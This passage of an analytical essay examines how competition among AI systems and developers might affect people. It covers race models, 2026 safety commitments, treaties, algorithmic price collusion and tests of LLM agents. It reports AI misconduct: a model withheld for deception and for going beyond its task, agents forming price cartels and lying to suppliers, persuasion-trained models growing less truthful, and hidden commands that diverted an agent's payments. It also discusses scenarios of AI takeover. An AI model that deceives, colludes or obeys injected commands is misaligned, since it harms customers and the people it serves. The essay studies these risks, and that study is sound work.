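Millidge uses human history to explain how competition can lead to cooperation. Our ancestors competed hard, and groups whose members helped one another beat individuals who did not. On this account, affection makes people reliable partners, and anger makes them punish cheats. Moral rules and political systems such as liberalism extend cooperation to strangers. Millidge does not think spare resources alone could have produced any of this. Alexander imagines rats that make art because food is plentiful, but Millidge expects plenty to produce mostly random drift.

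Readers of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a LessWrong copy of the talk, make two strong objections. One is that cooperation for advantage isn't friendship, because a partner who helps only when it benefits will stop when the benefit ends. The other is that AI systems could develop trust, reputation and even something like affection among themselves and leave people out, as companies can trade with one another without caring about anyone. A reply defending the talk concedes that this cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans".

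### Whether the conditions hold for people

Millidge lists six conditions under which competition produces cooperative values. Most of them seem easier to satisfy between AI systems than between AI systems and people.

The first is roughly equal power. Suppose the strongest AI system has 30% of all power and seven others have 10% each. It can defeat any one of them but would lose to any four, so it has to bargain. People would matter in such a world only if their support could change a result. A reader of *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that it might do so in a conflict between two AI systems too strong for humans to defeat. With 3% of all power, people could decide a contest between blocs holding 49% and 48%, but not one between blocs holding 60% and 37%.

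Cooperation also requires gains from trade. Humans want many things at different times, which gives them plenty to exchange. An AI system that wanted only paperclips and another that wanted only staplers would have less to offer each other. People can trade with AI systems as long as they have skills or property the systems want.

Memory and reputation matter because cheating is the better choice when two parties meet only once. In the insurers' game, a firm that drops its review gets 4 once, and then 2 in every later round if its partner retaliates for good. If it keeps the review, it gets 3 every round. Cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 50%. AI systems may operate for a long time and have excellent memories, so they could easily meet this condition. But a customer may not know whether the agent offering a deal cheated someone yesterday under another name.

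Cooperation also depends on communication. People exchange a few words a second, while AI systems could pass their internal states directly to one another. Millidge hopes brain-computer interfaces might eventually let people join in, though he admits he has no good answers for how humans should live in such a world.

Many human values also exist to prevent cheating, so they depend on cheating being possible but risky. AI systems might inspect one another's code so thoroughly that deception became impossible. They could then cooperate without needing loyalty or a sense of honour. They could not inspect people this way, which would give them a reason to prefer other AI systems as partners.

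The last condition is limited computing power. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. A system that could might cooperate only until theft became profitable. One LessWrong reader thinks this doesn't require great intelligence, since ordinary people drop a habit as soon as it stops being useful.

### Alliances and mergers

In an essay from January 2026, Millidge asks why the strongest AI system would not grow until it controlled everything. He compares this with strategy games, in which a larger empire can support more soldiers and conquer more land. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually wins, but human opponents see the danger and ally against the leader. After switching sides many times, the players often settle into two nearly equal blocs.

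Similar alliances might restrain an AI system that turned against people, provided that most other systems served people and defence was not much harder than attack. Millidge therefore recommends giving as many AI systems as possible at least some human values, even if they serve different owners.

But an alliance against a leader protects its members, and they may do better by dividing the gains than by continuing to fight. Millidge suggests that AI systems could escape a stalemate by agreeing to divide the universe according to their relative power. People without power would get no share unless one of the systems demanded one for them.

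Rivals might also merge. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to send a general, who might decide to become pharaoh himself. An AI system could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, avoiding the disadvantages of size that Buterin relies on. In his talk, Millidge compares such a merger to single cells joining to form animals, and accepts that it could lead back to a singleton. Each member would bring its own values, so the merged system might have a wider range of values than any one member did. According to one reader, a system with 1% of the bargaining power would get 1% of the weight in the merged system's goals. Some copies might also start to serve themselves, as cancer cells do, which would bring back some of the disadvantages of size.

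### What rivalry did for people in Europe

The best-known historical argument for having many powers comes from Europe. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel notes that Rome ruled over 80% of Europe's population, while no later power ruled more than about 20%. China, by contrast, repeatedly returned to a single empire. Scheidel argues that Europe's lasting division was the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution. He examines seven later occasions, from the sixth century to Napoleon, when a new empire might have formed in Europe, and finds that none came close.

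Rivalry could also have widened freedom. Kings who needed money for wars had to bargain with nobles and often with parliaments, as a Cato Institute review of the book explains. Competition also made it harder for elites to stop experiments, according to a review in Reason magazine. If one ruler suppressed an idea, its supporters could turn to another ruler. In an interview with Stanford News, Scheidel grants that empires provided peace and stability, though he thinks they tended to stifle dissent.

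Rivalry between states helped people with little power in Prussia. After Napoleon defeated its army in 1806, the government issued an edict in 1807 to end serfdom, as part of reforms meant to restore the country's strength. But states had competed in the same way for centuries while most Prussian peasants remained serfs. The rivalry helped them when the government came to see their freedom as a source of strength. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of dependence on people.

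Scheidel's main claim is about economic growth and what he calls "worldwide Western dominance", but that dominance did not bring freedom to the people Europeans dominated. Poland adopted a new constitution in 1791 that strengthened its government and extended political rights to many townspeople. Russia invaded the next year to overturn it, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Each wanted to stop its rivals from gaining too much and could do so by taking a share. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part, and by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia remained independent.

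Some weaker countries did use rivalry to protect themselves. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies, and neither empire wanted the other to take it. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central region independent as a buffer, although Siam had to give up large territories on both sides. In the same year, Ethiopia defeated an Italian army with the help of rifles from competing European suppliers. People who hope to live safely among rival AI powers would need a comparable advantage in position or strength, or a powerful ally that valued their freedom for its own sake.

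## The view that only a common authority or binding agreement can end the race

If people's safety depends on how rival powers happen to be aligned, as it did in Siam and Poland, they will naturally look for a way to end the rivalry. Proposals range from a treaty against one kind of AI to a single power over everything, an idea that would horrify many of the treaty's supporters.

### What a single authority could do

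Bostrom argues that a singleton, or single top authority, could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could stop arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows, and prevent a race to colonise space in which each group uses up resources to arrive first. It could also change which traits competition rewards. If companies that kept people in charge paid less tax, selection might favour them. A national government can try this today, but companies may move to a country that doesn't.

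A singleton could take forms other than a world government. If every advanced culture came to accept the same basic goals, Bostrom would count them as one agency, even without a capital or an army. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another could also spread, because once enough traders gave better terms to fellow followers, outsiders would gain by joining. A superintelligent machine might limit itself to a few background tasks, such as preventing war, and people might hardly notice it.

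Alexander hopes for a machine of this kind, which he calls a "Gardener". It would be a superintelligence that optimises for human values and has no rivals. He considers whether an authoritarian state could protect its people by shutting out competition, but concludes that less restrained foreign societies would eventually overtake it, so the protection would have to cover everyone. But a machine with slightly wrong values would have no rivals either, so the proposal depends on solving alignment first.

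A narrow treaty requires much less. Countries could agree not to train AI above a certain level of ability and to let inspectors into their data centres, while still competing over trade and territory. Many of the pressures on people would remain. Using AI below the limit, insurers could still drop human review and governments could replace officials. The treaty therefore suits someone who mainly fears a race to superintelligence better than someone who expects centuries of selection to wear away everything people value.

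The two ideas can also merge. In the *AI 2027* scenario, American and Chinese AI systems design a third system to enforce a treaty between the two countries, a duty that overrides any orders it later receives. If neither country could switch it off, the system would be close to a singleton with few duties.

### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a contest among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability matters much more for winning than reducing safety does.

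A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. It also takes on an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1.

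With µ = 2 and two completely hostile teams, s is 1 and nobody takes a risk. With five teams, s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team has become less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by gambling. The model gives these chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
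| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can see when cutting corners will help. A team that knows it is weak lowers its safety to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to lower its safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. With e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a team ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

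Reducing enmity lowers the risk a great deal. If e falls to 0.5, the risk for five teams that know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own drops from 60% to 20%. Adding teams can even make the race safer. When µ = 5, e = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

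These results depend heavily on the race having a finish line. In the model, the first AI decides the outcome, so only the winner's precautions matter, and careless teams don't lose customers along the way. The teams also choose once and cannot make deals, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements and mergers as ways out. Real AI companies release a new model every few months and have to sell it. If missing a release only means a bad quarter, they risk less by being cautious than teams that could lose the whole race.

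### What AI companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 with a commitment to pause if a model became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites a "collective action problem" in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers paused while others continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

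In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action and the difficulty of telling when a model had become dangerous, as well as competition. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies had finished, more powerful models were available.

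Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and made some promises that depend on its rivals. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also delay one if all its close competitors have strong protections and it has not matched them. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

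Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought, so the decision to drop it is weaker evidence than it seems that companies cannot restrain themselves. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards. They already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. The decision therefore shows that a leading company expects a pause to harm its competitive position, but it does not show how severe the harm would be.

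Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. A company can always rewrite its own rules, and Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May. Whatever the company's reasons, this gives people who want binding law a strong example.

OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as it had planned, is evidence against this view. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement on the one OpenAI had launched earlier in September, especially at working without human help. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said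 the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

OpenAI gave up a better product while its rivals were still releasing theirs, contrary to the simplest version of the race argument. But customers don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so caution was partly in OpenAI's own interest. The sacrifice was also short. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI showed that it could skip a release, which is a much smaller step than stopping development.

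Moonshot made a smaller but more measurable sacrifice. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Some customers would pay for that skill, but the model still leads the open-weight field.

The result was still far more dangerous than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible gain of 57.5, or about a sixth. It also published the weights, so other people can try to train the missing skill back in. Companies seem willing to make sacrifices that leave them in the race, but in none of these cases did a company have to decide whether to drop out.

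AI companies may want help ending the race. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei joined other industry leaders in September in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures. If they meant it, they are more like Carlsmith's two arming countries than his locusts. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it has.

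### What one government can stop

The US government restrained a leading AI company in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats these actions as licensing in practice, although a presidential order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

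A state with power over a company's exports was able to take the company's best models off the market for 19 days without a world government or even a new law. But the case does not show that a state will restrain its whole industry when a foreign rival is close behind, or that it will use such power fairly. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose how the framework worked, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a safety measure from a favour or a punishment.

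Some members of Congress want an open and much broader rule. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reported that in early December Sanders called AI a national emergency and again urged Congress to adopt a pause and a ban.

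The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. Any ban that aims to act early faces this difficulty. A law that names only superintelligence may apply too late, but naming the abilities that lead to it may cover ordinary products. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. That ban would affect fewer of today's uses, but AI companies already use AI to help write their software, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much help to allow.

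A purely American ban would also leave Moonshot and other foreign developers free to continue. Supporters can reply that the leading companies are American, so a ban would slow the most advanced work and give Washington something to offer in negotiations. Opponents can reply that foreign developers are only months behind. Both sides are right about the facts, and their underlying disagreement is about whether China would accept the offer.

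### Checking that everyone complies

Suppose 20 countries sign a treaty against superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of running a secret project. The chance that at least one cheats is 64%. If inspectors find and stop nine out of ten secret projects, the chance that at least one escapes them is about 10%. That risk would be excellent for a fishing treaty, where one violator takes some extra fish, but it is much less reassuring if a single secret project could overpower everyone else.

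Inspection also requires countries to reveal what they can do, and in the race model such knowledge makes competitors more reckless. Inspection may still be worthwhile, because treaty members could use what they learn to enforce a common limit, while the teams in the model can only adjust their own safety. But if the treaty collapsed after several years of inspections, its former members would return to the race knowing how close their rivals were.

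Whoever enforces the treaty gains power too. An agency that could enter any data centre and halt any project would see every company's secrets, and the countries that controlled its staff or budget could use those secrets. Giving the agency less power would reduce that danger but make cheating easier.

### When there is nobody outside

Bostrom acknowledges the dangers of a singleton. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system today, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and millions left. Under a bad world authority, people would have nowhere to go and nothing to compare it with. Such an authority might last forever if it also had very good surveillance.

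A good singleton could guard against this by preserving different societies within it. But those societies would exist with its permission, which a later ruler could withdraw. Its founders' moral mistakes could also last. For example, an authority formed in 1700 around the values of that time's great powers might have protected slavery.

In *Earth A Status Report*, written when he was asked to comment on Alexander's essay, the economist Robin Hanson argues that global government or global norms may themselves decay, and that competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust cure for the decay of large systems. He adds that central rulers might forbid people to settle distant places where they would be hard to control. Alexander objects that competition wears away things people value, but on Hanson's account it also removes institutions that have stopped working.

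These objections all apply less strongly to a narrow treaty. Its members would keep their own laws and could leave, and dissenters could still emigrate. But the right to leave also makes such a treaty fragile, because a country that leaves may restart the race.

### Whether one power or many is likelier

Even people who oppose a singleton may get one, because one AI system might defeat all the others. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely this is, a question they call the "polarity problem". They consider AI systems that seek power and can permanently disable an unprepared rival. In their simplest model, the leader wins if it can attack before the follower, which starts later, has built a defence.

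Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind. The defence is ready on day 101, one day too late. If scarce computing power made both tasks take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the defence would be ready on day 126, so both systems would survive. The time each system spends becoming powerful cancels out because both go through it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this simple model favours a single winner. In cybersecurity, attackers tend to have the advantage, at least when both sides spend little, because a defender has to find nearly every weakness and an attacker needs only one. An attack may also take less time than the follower's delay. Their conclusion changes when a system faces several rivals or isn't sure it is ahead. A leader with an 80% chance of defeating any one rival would have only a 33% chance of defeating five, if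 the outcomes were independent. It would also risk punishment from the survivors, so defence becomes more attractive.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks many powers are more likely than one because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits how fast a system can grow, and competitors are close together. The short lags between today's developers support the last point. But these lags would offer little protection if an attack took days and the nearest rival were three months behind.

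Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also tentatively prefer many superintelligences to one. If each has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity, a single winner gives people a 10% chance of a good outcome. Among a hundred, about ten would be aligned and might form alliances to protect people. This assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers all used the same flawed training method, all hundred systems could share the same fault. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people might die in a long war between AI systems, and that enough conflict could make having a single superintelligence safer.

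Their advice is hard to reconcile with that of Armstrong and colleagues, who would merge teams to make the race less reckless. Having fewer teams could widen the gaps between them and make the leader more likely to defeat everyone else. Having more teams would narrow the gaps, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that it would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems. A treaty that kept many developers below a dangerous level would avoid the choice between fewer and more teams, provided that inspectors could find any developer that exceeded that level.

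## What algorithms and AI agents do when they compete

Whether people are better off with one AI power or many depends partly on how competing systems treat them. Competition between sellers normally helps customers, because a seller who charges too much loses them to a rival. Competition stops helping if sellers learn not to undercut each other, or if misleading customers is an easier way to win them than serving them well. Economists have studied the first problem in pricing software for years. Experiments with AI agents are newer, and nearly all of them take place in simulations.

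### How pricing programs learn not to undercut each other

Members of a cartel usually have to talk to one another, but *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can reach a similar result without communicating or being told to collude. The programs used Q-learning, which means each kept a table of estimates of how much each action was worth in each situation and corrected them by trial and error. In the main experiment, two firms each chose among 15 prices. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

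After each choice, the program updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how heavily the latest result counts, and δ sets how much the program values the next period's profit. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95.

Suppose both firms charge a high price and earn 5 each per period. Continuing forever is worth 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100. One program tries a lower price and earns 8, because it takes some of its rival's customers. The rival cuts its price too, and the best entry in this new situation is 80. If the entry for cutting the price also started at 100, it falls to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 80) = 97.6. The entry for keeping the high price is still 100, so the program now rates keeping it above cutting it.

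The rival cuts its price because its table shows that it earns less by keeping its price high when a competitor's is low. Each program's reaction makes undercutting unprofitable for the other, though neither has a concept of a cartel. In the simulations, the programs typically responded to a price cut with a period of low prices and then gradually returned to the earlier level.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, usually until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured profits on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the level the firms would reach by acting as a monopoly. Average profits were between 70% and 90%. If two firms would earn 100 each by competing and 150 each as a monopoly, they would earn between 135 and 145 each at these levels.

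Most of the extra profit disappeared when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a cut. It also fell to 16% when the programs gave the next period's profit only 35% of the weight of the current period's. These results suggest that the high prices were not a mistake by programs that had not learned to compete. Adding competitors reduced the extra profit, though it remained substantial with three or four firms.

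The main doubt is about how long the programs take to learn. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That is more than 2,300 years if firms change prices daily, or about 19 months if they change them every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but *Artificial Collusion*, a later analysis of Q-learning, argues that the method finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to a firm. It also objects that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learned would help only if real rivals behaved like the simulated ones.

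### What happened at German petrol stations

German petrol stations must report every price change to a government office in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these records to look for the same effect in a real market. Their data covered every station from 2016 to 2018. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. They therefore looked for stations with abrupt changes, within four weeks, in at least two of three measures: how often they changed prices, by how much, and how quickly they responded to rivals. About 30% of stations met this test.

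Stations that buy software may have better managers, who could raise profits even without it. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office's decision should not depend on one local manager. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, roughly the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by about 9%.

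The increase depended on whether competitors also had the software. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 38% if both did. Average prices then rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds 2 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

If the software had simply predicted demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. The timing also suggests learning, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. By then, each was more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately.

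The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the increase in margins in two-station markets at 28%. In the version published in 2024, they found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software. In every version, they had to guess which stations used it, and they knew of no direct evidence that any company had acted anticompetitively.

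### Language models that set prices

A language model may not need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn about price wars, because its training text already describes them. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Fish and colleagues let language models set prices in a simulated market without telling them to collude. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions could make a large difference.

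Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which simulated firms run by language models came to specialise in different products, although they could not communicate directly. If two shops both sell bread and milk, and one then drops bread while the other drops milk, customers are left with only one seller for each. The same review describes work by Affonso in which a platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the biases of customers' shopping agents. The customers lost money, although the platform and sellers had made no agreement.

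Most such experiments use identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the repeated insurers' game, a seller gains by keeping the price high only if it values the next period's profit at least half as much as the current period's. A single seller less patient than that will undercut the high price and end the collusion.

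Real firms differ in their aims, data and instructions, so experiments with matching agents may exaggerate the risk of collusion. But many firms rent their agents from the same few AI companies, which could make their pricing more alike than the differences between the firms would suggest. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that it already uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares.

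### How the law treated shared rent software

Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it is poorly suited to programs that learn on their own to keep prices high. The US case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, was easier because competing landlords supplied their data to the same company. The Justice Department alleged that the landlords used the software to coordinate rents. In November 2025, RealPage accepted a three-year monitor and limits on its use of non-public data, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). Rico (2025) reports that RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing.

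The law firm Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that the agreement sets separate rules for running the software and training it. The software may no longer use competitors' non-public data when recommending a rent. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that some training data must be at least a year old, and that landlords must opt in manually before the software can accept its own recommendations. RealPage could therefore train a model on a flat's rent from 18 months ago, but could not recommend a rent using the private figure a rival landlord agreed yesterday.

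RealPage must also cooperate in the Justice Department's lawsuit against property management companies that used its software. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, though MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval final in its headline and preliminary in its summary.

Opinions differ on how much this will change. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, from the law firm Taft, tells landlords they can mostly continue with "business as usual." A critic quoted in Common Dreams objects that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The research on Q-learning supports this concern. Calvano's programs needed only each other's prices, which any shopper could see, so a ban on sharing private data would not have affected them.

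Some states have gone further. In October 2025, New York enacted a law against setting rents with software that combines data from several owners, even if the data are public. A California law in force since January 2026 covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law probably would not apply to two shops whose separate programs learned from each other's price tags, because the shops would have made no agreement and pressured no one.

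### Winning customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether AI models become less truthful when developers train them to win over an audience. Two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates or posts about real news stories. Another AI model simulated twenty people choosing the message they preferred from each pair.

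El and Zou then trained the models to write messages more like the winning ones. In one method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows this method's results on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The win rate is against the original model, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another AI model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading or false before | Misleading or false after |
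|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models also used more populist language in campaign statements and more often encouraged harmful behaviour on social media. In one sales pitch, a model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it gave the death toll as 80, when the article had reported at least 78. The models made these errors even though El and Zou had told them to remain truthful.

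The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation. This refers to Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance. Llama's misleading sales pitches, for example, increased by about three in 1,024. Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, which suggests a real tendency. The exception was Llama's false posts on social media, which became less common.

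When El and Zou described the simulated audience using facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism increased again. On average, election disinformation did not change and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The gains in persuasion seem more reliable. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), although this test measured appeal, not honesty.

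The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of competition from those of pursuing approval. A company with no rivals could train its model on whatever sold best and get the same misleading pitches. Competition gives companies a stronger motive to do this, but it lets disappointed customers switch to a rival. The simulated buyers never received the watch case, so they could not return it or write a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims. As with the selection argument, the outcome depends largely on whether customers can see what they are getting.

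Developers can impose limits too. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They met no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

### Agents that buy and sell

Customers might be harder to mislead if they had AI agents of their own. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest-priced business that offered all the items and features the customer wanted, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating.

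The researchers valued a suitable purchase at twice its average price. If the dishes a customer wanted cost $20 on average, getting them was worth $40, so an agent that paid $18 gained $22 for its customer. If the restaurant lacked outdoor seating, the purchase was worth nothing and the customer lost the $18.

The strongest agents came close to the best possible result when they had a search tool that returned the three best matches. They did worse with ordinary search, but the leading commercial models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes. That rule ignored features such as parking, which the agents could ask about, so talking to businesses helped customers find things that menus and prices did not show.

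When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Agents also accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food or lowering its prices.

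Some agents were also easy to deceive. Bansal and colleagues added false awards, invented reviews and hidden commands to business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, but the hidden commands often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. The models are now at least a year old, and the agents had no chance to learn from bad purchases. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its ability.

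Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, studies competition between sellers over a longer period. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI, the agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and a model's score is its average over five runs. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

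AI agents' behaviour has varied from model to model. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reported that in April GPT-5.5 won with honest tactics, while Claude Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. That account came from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, although he cited Andon Labs' results.

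Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Opus 5 had averaged about $11,200 when running a business alone. This rough comparison suggests that attempted collusion did not restore the profits of a seller without rivals. Customers may have gained from the lower price when GPT-5.6 Sol broke its promise.

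These results are weak evidence about real shops. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* points out that the models knew they were in a simulation. The score counted only money, and no court or regulator could punish the models. However, they behaved worse in the Arena than when they ran a business alone, a difference that El and Zou's experiment could not have shown.

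### When everyone sends an agent

Agents can also harm their users without deceiving anyone, by all making the same choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose routes. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip made the agents crowd onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the busy road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. Two other model families shifted the same way but did not lock onto one road.

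People in the same situation took the emptier road. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people, so someone who sent an agent would have been better off choosing the road themselves. The result may reverse if different users' agents run on different models, because those agents would be less likely to reason their way to the same road.

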